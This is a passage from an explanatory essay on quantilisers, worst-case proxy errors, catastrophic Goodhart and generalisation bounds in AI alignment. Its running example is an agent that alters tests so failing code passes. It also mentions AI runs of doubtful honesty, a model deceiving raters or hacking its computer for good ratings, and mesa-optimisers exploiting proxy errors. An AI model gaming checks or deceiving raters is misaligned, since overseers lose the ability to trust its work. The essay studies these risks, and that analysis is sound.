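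The improvement comes from the σ of 20 for altering the tests. If σ had been 1 there, as it was for the rest, the same calculation would have produced an agent that alters the tests one time in five. The bound would also have been false, because the true error of 20 would have been twenty standard deviations. To get the benefit, the designer needs a proxy whose uncertainty is high where it is wrong.

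Gillen's examples, which are solved numerically, use made-up densities and true utilities between 0 and 1. Some of the resulting policies are exact quantilisers, and others leave out the highest-scoring actions because the estimates for those actions are too noisy.

There is a complication in how Gillen sets up the game. The adversary does not choose from the V that satisfy the bound above. Instead, Gillen uses Taylor's 2015 result that no nonnegative cost can rise by more than a factor of 1/q when the policy's highest density ratio is 1/q. Treating surprise as the cost turns a limit on average surprise under γ into a limit, 1/q times larger, on average surprise under p. The adversary may choose any V that meets this second limit. The uncertainty set therefore depends on the chosen policy, and it allows more surprise the further the policy moves from γ. (A negative log density can be below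 zero, so Gillen first has to add a constant to it. He lists the slack that this creates when φ is confident as a problem still to solve.)

Every V that satisfies the original bound also satisfies the second one, so the guarantee is valid. But the second limit can also admit V that the original bound rules out, which changes the answer. In the simplified example, if the adversary were held to the original bound, the agent's density ratio would be proportional to max(U − τ, 0)/σ². The agent would fix the cause 53% of the time, rewrite the function 47% of the time and alter the tests about one time in 1,800. Its guarantee would be 4.91 instead of 4.68. The policy-dependent set removes unreliable actions completely, whereas the original bound only makes them very rare.

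A commenter on the post argued that the solution must be γ restricted to some subset of actions and rescaled, because for a given q one can always improve the policy by moving probability from its worst actions to better ones that are still below their cap. Gillen agreed, and described the result as quantilising by a lower bound on value instead of by the proxy itself. The lower bound shifts whenever the policy changes, so the subset need not be the top of the proxy's ranking.

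### Almost every regulariser has an adversary

A commenter on Gillen's post objected that almost every regulariser solves some max-min problem, giving the KL penalty as an example, and compared this to how any sensible optimisation can be presented as Bayesian. The claim can be proved for any convex penalty, meaning one where the penalty of a mixture of two policies is never higher than the same mixture of their penalties.

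Take any convex penalty Ω(p). Define the uncertainty set as all V for which the proxy overrates no policy by more than that policy's penalty:

E<sub>p′</sub>[U − V] ≤ Ω(p′) for every policy p′

By this definition, the loss under p is at most Ω(p). Because Ω is convex, some V in the set reaches that limit. A convex surface has a plane that touches it at p and never rises above it. Such a plane gives each policy's expected value of some function of actions, and that function serves as the error. So maximising E<sub>p</sub>[U] − Ω(p) is the same as maximising the worst-case true utility over this set.

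The argument works just as well for a silly penalty. Suppose the designer dislikes rewriting functions and subtracts 10 times the probability that the policy rewrites one. The matching uncertainty set contains every V for which the proxy overrates rewriting by at most 10 points and overrates nothing else. The max-min policy for this set always alters the tests and never rewrites a function.

Only unusual penalties can't be expressed as the worst-case loss over a fixed set of errors. That loss is always convex in p, so no fixed set can match a non-convex penalty, such as a constant penalty for any departure from γ. If the uncertainty set may depend on the policy, even these penalties can be matched, because the set for each p can be chosen to make the worst-case loss equal the penalty.

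*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a general version for reinforcement learning, where actions lead from one state to another. Maximising any concave objective (subject to a mild continuity condition) is equivalent to a problem in which an adversary picks a new reward function and is penalised for moving away from the original. The regularised policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for the reward that the adversary picks. A penalty on the squared density ratio corresponds to penalising the adversary for mean-square changes to the reward, and a KL penalty corresponds to penalising it by the logarithm of an exponential average, as in the table.

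Husain and colleagues see this as a reason to use regularised policies, since it means such policies are robust to something. They also ran small experiments with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that adds a bonus for acting randomly. They trained it to balance a pendulum with a reward that was too high in bad states, by roughly 5 points wherever the true reward was −5 or lower. They then measured its performance on the true reward. A moderate bonus for randomness did better than none, but the largest they tried hurt performance. A second simulated task, with a running robot, gave the same pattern. In these two cases, then, regularisation helped against an error that no adversary had optimised, though the theorem could not be used to work out how strong the regularisation should be.

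The commenter saw no reason in the same mathematics to prefer one regulariser to another. Brekelmans and colleagues strengthen this point by noting that a single policy can correspond to many different adversaries, depending on which penalty is assumed to lie behind it and how strong that penalty is. For example, a bonus for randomness and a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution lead to the same policy, because they differ only by a constant, but they provide guarantees against different sets of rewards. So one can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone which errors it guards against.

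Researchers have continued to find such pairs. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the uncertainty set for a bonus on visiting a wide variety of states. With this bonus, the adversary responds to the agent's overall pattern of visits, whereas with a bonus for random actions it responds only to the choice made in each state. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the same convex duality to agents trained with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning.

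Gillen replied that his particular problem is the one people need to solve. He said that they want to maximise average utility without selecting for the proxy's upward errors, and that his bound has an intuitive meaning and doesn't require guessing a number.

This is the right kind of reply, because a limit on the proxy's average surprise over ordinary actions could be checked before anyone chose a regulariser. The bound in the rewriting example only restates the penalty, and there is no other reason to believe it. But the reply supports only the original bound under γ. The derivation moves to a policy-dependent set for convenience, and that step removes the top actions completely instead of making them very rare. The reply also does not justify the worst-case assumption.

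### Heavy-tailed errors as a test

Treating a bound as a factual claim also gives us a way to choose among the four, because some proxies will satisfy one and violate another. The differences are especially clear when errors are heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed under γ if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Very large errors are then rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

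For a heavy-tailed error, no finite k satisfies the exponential bound, whatever the value of β. The average of exp(e/β) is at least exp(x/β) multiplied by the chance that e exceeds x, and that product grows without limit as x increases. A limit on the error of every action fails too, but the average error and the root-mean-square error may both be finite. The KL penalty's guarantee therefore no longer applies, but the quantiliser's may.

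Kwa and colleagues reached a matching conclusion without using an adversary. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Such a policy almost always behaves like the base policy, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. If it produces outputs scoring at least t with probability c/t, the average score rises by about c or more. The KL divergence increases by roughly (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the probability of such outputs under the base policy. In a heavy tail, this increase shrinks to zero as t grows.

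They illustrate the result with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Suppose every action is truly worth zero and the proxy's errors under γ follow this curve. The errors have an average size of about 1.1 and a root-mean-square of about 1.7, and the probability of a score above one million is about one in a billion billion. A policy that raises this probability to one in ten thousand increases the average proxy score by about 150, while the average true utility stays at zero. The KL divergence is only about 0.003, so with β = 1 the KL penalty barely changes. The penalty is about 10<sup>14</sup> under the average-error bound and about 165,000 under the root-mean-square bound, so either one would rule the policy out.

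Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which a policy gets a very high proxy reward but no more true utility than the base policy, "catastrophic Goodhart". They extend the proof to language models, which build a text piece by piece and receive a score at the end. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training, with an outcome that depends on the details, and they don't claim that training will necessarily find catastrophic policies. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed.

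Choosing from the top of the proxy's ranking does not solve the problem in general either. Kwa and colleagues found that an agent that accepts only actions scoring above a threshold also loses its advantage as the threshold rises, if the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than V. That agent is a quantiliser with q approaching zero. The max-min quantiliser avoids this limit only because k stops q from shrinking.

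Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text that a language model handles) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards mostly looked close to normal and therefore light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a KL divergence of about 13.

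Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and these models were small by 2026 standards. Also, only finitely many texts have a given length, so strictly speaking no reward model can be heavy-tailed over them. The exponential bound must then hold for some k, but that k may be too large for the bound to be useful, as it was for the failing program.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the proxy's heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

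Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that true performance falls when training pushes too hard against a learned reward, which seems to conflict with the hopeful result for light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because whatever produces a high error may also make the output worse. The max-min guarantee doesn't need independence, because it already lets the adversary place errors on the worst actions. But it does need values of β and k for which the exponential bound holds, and light tails ensure only that a finite k exists when β is large enough.

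## Where could a known bound on the error come from?

Even if a finite k exists, a designer can use it only if they know its value or an upper bound on it. To find such a bound by measurement, the designer must be able to sample actions from γ and learn V for each one. The bound must hold for the actual V, not just something that resembles it, and nothing relevant may change between measuring the error and letting the agent act.

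The agent can choose actions in different proportions from γ, because the density ratio accounts for that, but the model assumes that each action's error and γ stay fixed. If new circumstances make some actions up to twice as common under γ as they were during measurement, the average error can double.

### Measuring the error on held-out actions

Gillen proposes to get the bound from machine learning theory. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) defines a generalisation bound as an upper limit that holds, with high probability, on a model's average loss on new data. Here the model is the proxy and the loss is the size of its error.

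The simplest way to get one is to set aside some labelled actions that played no part in training the proxy. The designer computes the proxy's average error on them and adds an allowance for bad luck in the sampling. The allowance comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The best known is Hoeffding's. If every error is between 0 and R in size, then n independent draws from γ give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

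E<sub>γ</sub>|e| ≤ sample average + R√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

With utilities between 0 and 1, R is 1, and 10,000 labelled actions give an allowance of about 0.012 at 95% confidence. A designer who measures an average error of 0.008 can therefore use k = 0.02, as in the uniform example. There is still a 5% risk that the true error exceeds the bound, but Gillen notes that nothing optimises against it. An agent searching for high proxy scores can't make the designer's sample less representative.

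The range R has to come from somewhere other than the sample. Gillen assumes that true utility is between 0 and 1. (His loss, a negative log density, can still be arbitrarily large. Bazinet and colleagues describe a standard repair for a similar loss, which is to keep the predicted probability at or above a fixed minimum.) If the errors could be as large as 10,000, the same 10,000 labels would give an allowance of about 122. If errors have no limit, no sample can bound their average, because an action too rare to appear in the sample could have an error large enough to break any bound.

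### Bounds computed from the training data

A designer with no labels to spare can try to derive a bound from the data that trained the proxy. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier whose true error rate was estimated at 1.8%. The figure appears to come from Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) reports that their bounds on that dataset ranged from 16% to 22%. These bounds are loose, but they improved on older theory, which gave vacuous bounds (no better than saying the error rate is at most 100%) for even quite small networks on the same data.

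Gillen made up the bounds in his toy examples, setting them more than ten times higher than the actual loss to reflect this looseness. In the uniform example, a designer whose proxy has an average error of 0.02, but who can prove only that the error is at most 0.2, would choose q = 0.63. Given the true error, that agent's worst case is about 0.65, while a designer who knew the exact error could guarantee 0.80. A loose bound therefore makes the agent less useful, but the guarantee remains valid.

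Theory has improved since then, but Bazinet and colleagues still describe most bounds for deep learning as vacuous, impossible to compute, or restricted to special kinds of model. They instead prove a bound for a simpler model, then measure how often it disagrees with the model of interest. For error rates, measuring disagreement needs only unlabelled data, which would help where labels for V are expensive.

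Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds for language models with billions of parameters, fine-tuned on tasks whose answers a program can check. Their bounds come within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The method subtracts an allowance that grows with the number of bits needed to describe how fine-tuning changed the model. By their formula, the allowance for a change of 100 bits learned from 10,000 prompts is about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, while a change of a million bits makes the bound vacuous. They therefore compressed the changes heavily, and the compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

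Their theorem requires a known range for the reward, and they do not consider environments that change between training and deployment. They also show that most of the allowance disappears, leaving a Hoeffding-type term, when the designer has a labelled sample that had no influence on the choice of model. Held-out data is therefore the better source of a bound when it is available.

Such a result is also hard to use here because the reward in these experiments is the checker's verdict, which corresponds to U. A model that learned to alter the tests could have a high certified accuracy. To bound the error, the designer needs a separate measurement of V for each action.

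### What a sample misses

Suppose one action has probability 10<sup>−6</sup> under γ and an error of 10,000. It adds 0.01 to the average error. In a sample of 10,000 actions it has about a 1% chance of appearing, so the designer will almost certainly miss it and underestimate the average error by 0.01. If it does appear once, it adds 1 to the sample average, a hundred times its true contribution.

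An error of 0.01 in k is harmless to an agent that imitates γ, but a 0.001-quantiliser makes its chosen actions 1,000 times as likely as γ does. If the bad action ranks near the top, the agent takes it one time in 1,000, for an expected loss of 10 points. The theorem still holds, because the true k includes the 0.01 and the penalty k/q is therefore at least 10, but the designer could not have known that from the sample.

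The designer would have got a warning from Hoeffding's inequality only by knowing that errors could reach 10,000. Even then, reducing the inequality's allowance for sampling error to 0.01 would take about 1.5 trillion labels. Sharper inequalities need far fewer, but no method works well on a sample that doesn't contain the action, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires three million draws.

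Heavy-tailed errors are therefore the hardest to bound from data. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of its errors, where an ordinary sample gives the least information.

Quantilisers with a small q need a very precise k even when errors are small. In the uniform example, q = 0.001 is the best choice only if k is 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If errors are at most 1 and the sample contains none, a designer would still need about six million labelled actions to be 95% confident of that bound. Gillen suggests, as a very rough intuition, that a 0.001-quantiliser over human behaviour would be about as capable as the best person in a thousand. If so, even that modest gain over ordinary people would require more evidence than most designers could collect.

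Checking for errors takes fewer human labels if people label the actions that the quantiliser proposes rather than ordinary ones. The bad action has a 95% chance of appearing in 3,000 proposals from the 0.001-quantiliser. Producing these proposals takes about three million draws from γ, but the proxy can score the draws automatically, so people need to judge only the 3,000 proposals. This works where people can evaluate a proposal without carrying it out. It also makes the worst-case bound less necessary, because it estimates the chosen policy's error directly.

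### The cost of a wrong k

In the uniform example, a designer who believes k = 0.02 chooses q = 0.2. The table shows the agent's real guarantee for different values of the true average error.

| Actual k | Guarantee with q = 0.2 | Best attainable guarantee | Guarantee of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.890 | 0.937 | 0.498 |
| 0.02 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.480 |
| 0.04 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.460 |
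| 0.2 | −0.100 | 0.368 | 0.300 |

The designer has good reason to round k up. The agent gives up about 0.05 if k is ten times too high, but if k is ten times too low, it gives up about 0.47 and has a worse guarantee than plain imitation.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, analysed how quantilisers fail without assuming any particular k. He imagined plotting each action's proxy score against its error, which he calls its cost. In the favourable case, most actions have modest scores and small errors, a thin tail has higher scores and still small errors, and an even thinner tail has the highest scores and enormous errors. A quantiliser does well there if its cut-off falls in the right place. If q is too large, the agent mostly takes mediocre actions, and if q is too small, every action it might take has a large error. In the unfavourable case, every high-scoring action has a large error.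 No cut-off helps then, and Armstrong concludes that the designer has chosen a terrible proxy.

A correct k protects against the worst of this, since the max-min guarantee can never be higher than what some action achieves. An underestimated k produces a cut-off so strict that only harmful actions pass it. But k is a single average, so the designer can't use it to find where the harmful actions are on Armstrong's plot.

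As a remedy, Armstrong proposes changing the task instead of the estimate. The designer would give the agent a capped goal, such as making one paperclip, and leave suitable tools and materials within reach, so that at least one safe policy scores close to the maximum. That policy would probably have many similar ones near it. This replaces a measured bound with a human prediction about what the agent can do safely, and Armstrong accepts that the prediction may be wrong.

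*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats its quantiliser's threshold as a given parameter, which leaves the designer to choose it, and lists as an open question when an agent could adapt it from experience. Gillen sees a slight advantage in deriving q from a measured bound, because people may be less tempted to lower q later for better performance.

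### Whose ordinary behaviour?

A designer might also argue for a bound from the competence of the people who supply γ. Carey calls demonstrations "k-adequate" if the demonstrators lose at most k on average from the part of true performance that the proxy leaves out. The reasoning is that a good teacher will demonstrate whatever the instructions omit. For example, a teacher who forgets to write "don't fall over" will still demonstrate walking without falling over.

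The argument depends on the teachers caring about V. Programmers whose bonuses depend on passing tests might alter the tests 10% of the time instead of 2%, and that response alone would add 2 to the average error instead of 0.4. The people whose behaviour is easiest to record may be working towards the same proxy that the designer wants to check.

Taylor raised a different doubt in 2015. Most ordinary actions may be either very good or very bad because of remote consequences that nobody traces, as when a delayed phone call changes who meets whom. The expected harm from ordinary behaviour would then be high, but an equally high expected benefit would cancel it. Taylor worried that a quantiliser could keep most of the harm and lose the benefit.

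If actions in the uniform example turn out 1,000 points better or worse than their proxy values, equally often, the average size of the error is 1,000. Even imitation is then guaranteed only about −1,000, although its true average is 0.5, so a max-min agent with the option of doing nothing would never act.

Limiting the signed average, so that the benefits cancel the costs, does not rescue the quantiliser. Carey proves that if the proxy can underrate an action by at most c, and overrates ordinary actions by at most k on signed average, a quantiliser's penalty is

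k/q + c(1 − q)/q

The extra term covers the possibility that all the hidden benefits belong to actions the quantiliser avoids. With k = 0.02, q = 0.2 and c of only 0.1, the guarantee in the uniform example falls to 0.40, below imitation's 0.48. With c = 1,000, the extra term alone is 4,000.

These are worst cases. If remote consequences are unrelated to the proxy score, a quantiliser gets good ones as often as bad ones and loses nothing on average. That seems likelier for a delayed phone call, but it is an extra assumption about the error that neither bound includes.

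The designer also has to choose what to sample from. Carey and a student volunteer produced the 3,835 demonstrations for the hopping robot, so γ there reflects the habits of two people. The top 1% of those demonstrations is 38, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games would be only four.

A generative model trained on human behaviour can supply as many samples as the designer wants, though each one still needs a label. The model also has its own k, because an imperfect imitation may give a probability of one in a million to an action that no person would take, and an error measured on human actions won't include it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* also argues that quantilising such a model seems to gain little, because making the quantiliser more powerful than the underlying model also makes it about that much more dangerous.

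A very broad γ avoids dependence on particular people, but Gillen thinks it would make the problem harder. Useful plans are so rare under a uniform distribution over plans that the agent would need a tiny q, and therefore an extremely tight bound, in a setting where tight bounds are difficult to get.

### Do human labels measure V?

Everything so far assumed that someone could look at an action and report its true utility. Gillen's plan for a task-specific assistant is to collect demonstrations of the task done well and badly, with human labels for how good the outcomes were. But a person's label is also an estimate. If L is the label, the held-out data bounds the average of |U − L|, and

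E<sub>γ</sub>|U − V| ≤ E<sub>γ</sub>|U − L| + E<sub>γ</sub>|L − V|

The data contain no information about the last term. More labels of the same kind don't reduce it, however many the designer collects.

In the failing-program example, suppose that reviewers judge the four ordinary responses correctly but give altered tests a 10, because they look only at the test report. The measured average error is then 0.6 instead of 1. The designer chooses q = 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the agent alters the tests one time in fifteen instead of one in thirty. The designer calculates a guarantee of 4.8, but it is really about 3.5. (With the V in the table the agent does happen to average 4.8, because it also rewrites functions and fixes causes more often.)

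The mistake is likely to be of this kind, since whatever makes an action look good to the proxy may also make it look good to a reviewer. METR had difficulty deciding which of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs counted as honest successes, which shows that even specialists can find V hard to label. A commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that if an AI is trained to get good ratings, the best-rated plan might be to deceive the raters or hack the computer. Ratings collected afterwards would show no error for that plan.

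Designers can reduce the problem by spending more on each label. A reviewer who reads the changed code, or runs the program for a month, would catch the altered tests. But labels of that quality are expensive, and the rare errors described above require millions of them.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a model's predictions into sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. It gives a max-min problem in which data justify the uncertainty set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies a decision maker who sees some features of a case, such as a chest X-ray, and must act without knowing the label, such as the patient's disease. The prediction set contains the true label with at least the chosen probability, 1 − α. The decision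 maker's utility is a known function of the action and the label.

They prove that if the prediction set is all the decision maker has to go on, and α is below one half, the best rule is to take the action with the highest worst-case utility over the labels in the set. This rule is best against the least favourable data distribution consistent with the coverage probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) links this to the fact that a prediction set gives no probabilities for the labels inside it, so the decision maker cannot compute an average.

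In the X-ray experiment, antibiotics are worth 10 for pneumonia and 3 for COVID-19, quarantine is worth 3 and 10, and further testing is worth 7 and 8. If the set contains only those two diseases, the rule selects further testing, which is worth at least 7.

The next theorem from Kiyani and colleagues does not assume an adversarial data distribution. Suppose that the decision maker knows the full distribution and wants the highest utility level that the outcome will reach with probability 1 − α, averaged over cases. The theorem shows that, for this objective, applying the max-min rule to some well-designed prediction set does exactly as well as the best possible policy.

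They also give an algorithm that builds such sets from any predictive model and a finite sample of labelled cases. In the X-ray experiment, a policy that maximised expected utility under the model's calibrated probabilities took no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, the max-min policy reduced this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a film recommendation task with α = 0.05, it recommended 75% fewer films that users disliked, and average utility fell by 15%.

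The finite-sample guarantee requires the labelled cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds, for example, if they are all independent draws from the same population. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so coverage could be poor for some kinds of patient and better for others. Finally, it concerns a quantile, so the outcome may be arbitrarily bad in the remaining fraction α of cases. Taylor's guarantee concerns a mean, which includes rare disasters at their full size.

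Most importantly, the utility function must be known, which it is not in proxy optimisation. Kiyani and colleagues leave the effect of a misspecified utility function to future work.

One could still try to apply the method by treating each action as a case and its true utility as the label. The sets would then cover V(a) with probability 1 − α for actions drawn from γ. But an optimiser chooses actions by their scores instead of drawing them from γ, which breaks exchangeability. By Taylor's bound for quantilisers, the chance that a chosen action's true utility lies outside its set can rise by at most a factor of 1/q under a q-quantiliser. With α = 0.001 and q = 0.01, that chance could be as high as 10%.

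Alternatively, the label could be the whole function V. V doesn't depend on which action the agent picks, just as a patient's disease doesn't depend on which treatment the doctor picks, so selecting actions would no longer break the coverage. This might work for a company whose many users each have their own V, if it could learn some of those functions in full. But it wouldn't work for a designer with only one V, who has no earlier cases to calibrate on.

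## Why assume the worst error when nobody is choosing it?

A designer who has measured k still needs a reason to judge policies by the worst V that k allows. Gillen's tentative explanation can be spelt out in three steps:

1. The optimiser chooses actions with a high U.
2. U is V + e, so an action can score highly because V is high or because e is high. The chosen actions therefore tend to have larger errors than ordinary ones.
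3. The error works against the optimiser, so we should treat it as hostile, within the known bound.

The second step is the optimiser's curse again. *AISC team report*, from a research team at AI Safety Camp, shows that the curse holds for proxies under mild assumptions.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Selection picks among errors that existed before the optimiser started searching, whereas the adversary sees the policy first and then tailors the errors to it. Both make the chosen action worse than it looks, but by amounts that can be very different.

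### A thousand actions

Suppose γ covers 1,000 equally likely actions, and V and e are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution for each one. The highest of the 1,000 proxy scores averages about 4.6. Because V and e have the same spread, each contributes half of that, so the top-scoring action has an expected true utility and an expected error of about 2.3 each. Its expected true utility is only half its expected score, but still higher than the true utility of about 99% of the available actions.

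A designer facing the same problem might know only U, γ and the average size of the error, which is 0.80. Within that bound, the adversary can put an error of about 798 on the top action, but only by making the proxy exactly right about the other 999 actions. The table compares this worst error with the error that selection produces.

| Policy | Average proxy | Expected error | Worst error within the bound | Guarantee | Expected true utility |
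|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate γ | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Sample from the top 62% | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.30 | −0.42 | 0.44 |
| Sample from the top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 7.98 | −5.50 | 1.24 |
| Sample from the top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 79.8 | −76 | 1.88 |
| Take the 99th-percentile action | 3.29 | 1.64 | 798 | −795 | 1.64 |
| Take the top action | 4.58 | 2.29 | 798 | −793 | 2.29 |

Under the max-min rule, the agent samples from roughly the top 62%, which is not much better than imitation. If it could also do nothing, at a value of zero, it would do nothing, because −0.42 is less than zero. Optimising does select for error in this example, but taking the top action is still the best choice, so the selection is no reason to optimise less.

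The adversary's error is about 3 times the expected error for the recommended policy and about 350 times for the top action. So the model overstates the error more the harder a policy optimises, and the recommended caution comes from this overstatement. The overstatement also grows with the number of actions. With a million actions instead of 1,000, the top action's expected error rises from 2.3 to about 3.4, while the adversary's error for it rises from 798 to about 798,000.

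Most of the adversary's power comes from choosing which action gets which error. Suppose it could choose only the sizes of the errors, with the proxy scores fixed, and a random shuffle assigned them to actions. Every action would have the same expected error, at most 0.80, so every policy would lose the same amount in expectation and the max-min choice would be the action with the highest proxy score. Real selection is worse than a shuffle because errors are larger where U is high, but in this example it is much closer to the shuffle than to the adversary.

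The adversary also makes a different kind of error. If V is an ordinary draw and e happens to be 798, the action's score will be about 798, which anyone looking at the scores will notice. The adversary instead gives the top action a true utility of −793 and leaves its score at 4.6. This makes a disaster look like a fairly good option, whereas selection among independent errors mostly finds fairly good options with inflated scores that make them look excellent. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post that derives quantilisers from a similar worst-case rule, describes the problem as one of "spikes", where some utility function in the set spikes downward at whichever single action the agent proposes.

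A floor on V would rule out true utilities that seem absurd, such as −793, but it need not change the recommendation. If the floor were −5, the top action would guarantee −5 instead of −793, but sampling from the top 62% would still guarantee −0.42. No policy can guarantee more, because the uncertainty set still contains the V that lowers every score above −0.42 to −0.42. The rule rejects the top action once the adversary can set its true utility more than about 5 points below its score.

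### The 99th-percentile action

Gillen was dissatisfied with the adversarial explanation partly because, intuitively, taking the action at the 99th percentile should be fine under slightly different assumptions. The example supports this intuition. That action has an expected true utility of 1.64, nearly four times that of the max-min policy, and its guarantee of −795 comes entirely from spikes that the bound on average error allows.

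A small change in the assumptions can improve the guarantee. The same 1,000 errors have a root-mean-square of 1. A designer who knew that figure could guarantee 0 instead of −0.42, with a policy that averages 0.89, because the adversary could put an error of only about 32 on any one action. The largest of the 1,000 errors is typically about 3.2. A designer who knew that limit could take the top action and be sure of about 1.3, and even the 99th-percentile action would be guaranteed to score slightly above 0. All three designers apply the max-min rule to the same proxy, but they know different amounts about large errors.

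A designer who knew the distributions of V and e could calculate which action has the highest expected true utility and take it every time. Gillen gives such a case, with heavy-tailed errors, where a particular percentile is best and the agent does not need to randomise.

The bound k limits the average size of the error but not how the error relates to U. The max-min rule assumes the worst possible relationship, so defending the rule requires a reason for that assumption other than selection.

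### A guarantee for every V

One defence is that the adversary is a way of expressing robustness and was never meant to describe anything. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a post by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, argues that a designer can't escape Goodhart's law just by averaging over several candidate utility functions. It suggests that an adversary calls for randomised strategies, and that quantilising is a useful one. In the discussion below the post, a reader remarks that a superintelligent adversary seems like something to avoid. The reply, apparently from Demski, is that a story about an actual adversary can justify quantilisers but isn't necessarily the best way to understand them. Robustness means that a property holds for every possibility in some range, and a game against an opponent who picks the possibility is a convenient way to describe "for every".

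Mathematically, the guarantee that the policy averages at least −0.42 for every V in the uncertainty set holds whether or not anyone chooses V. Similarly, an engineer who certifies a bridge for every load up to 40 tonnes doesn't assume that somebody will search for the worst load.

But this reply only explains what the guarantee means, and the designer still has to decide whether the guarantee is worth having. According to the same reply, people who want stronger guarantees give up some performance by the usual standards of decision theory. In the 1,000-action example, they give up about 1.85 points of expected true utility, the difference between 2.29 and 0.44. The engineer's guarantee is worth having because lorries of every weight up to 40 tonnes do cross bridges. A guarantee that covers a proxy with 999 perfect scores and one error of 798 is worth much less, unless the designer has some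 reason to think that proxies go wrong like that.

The designer might appeal to decision theory to justify assuming the worst. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* claims that worst-case reasoning already underlies Bayesian decision theory, in which agents maximise expected utility. Bayesians reject other ways of deciding on the grounds that an adversary could exploit them, for example by leading someone with circular preferences through a series of trades, each for a small fee, back to where they started. A commenter replies that Bayesian theory rejects worst-case reasoning completely. The trades dramatise an argument for consistent preferences, and that argument doesn't depend on anyone offering them. Read that way, it doesn't support assuming the worst about V.

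Demski also likes quantilisers because one can safely optimise harder when one is more certain about the utility function. In the max-min model, a smaller k gives a smaller q. Demski suspects that no degree of accuracy short of perfection justifies unlimited optimisation, though he acknowledges that this may be wrong. The example with 1,000 actions is a counterexample to the general claim, because selecting harder keeps raising expected true utility even though the proxy is half noise.

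Sometimes there is a real adversary. The reply under Demski's post gives the example of a mesa-optimiser, an optimising process with its own goal that arises inside a system as it searches for solutions. It could produce plans that score well because they exploit the proxy's errors. People can do the same, as when a supplier learns how a buyer's scoring system works and designs products to suit it. In these cases the errors respond to the policy, so the third step of the argument is much more reasonable. But this defends the max-min rule only where such an adversary is plausible and the bound limits what it can do.

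### When the harm really is at the top

Errors could also fall in the worst places without anyone putting them there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a mechanism in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values, with a cost function that limits how much of everything there can be at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

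If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is provably at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the first two start at 3 each:

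| State | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | U | V | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | −12.8 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Highest proxy utility | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

The error is negative at first because U leaves out two good things. It rises throughout because the robot makes each gain in the proxy by reducing the attributes that the proxy omits, so the error is largest where the optimiser ends up, even though nobody chose it. The first four points of proxy utility add 1.2 to true utility, and the next four or so subtract 5.9.

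How bad this can get depends on a condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call compactness. Roughly, it holds if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. They prove that it holds exactly when optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

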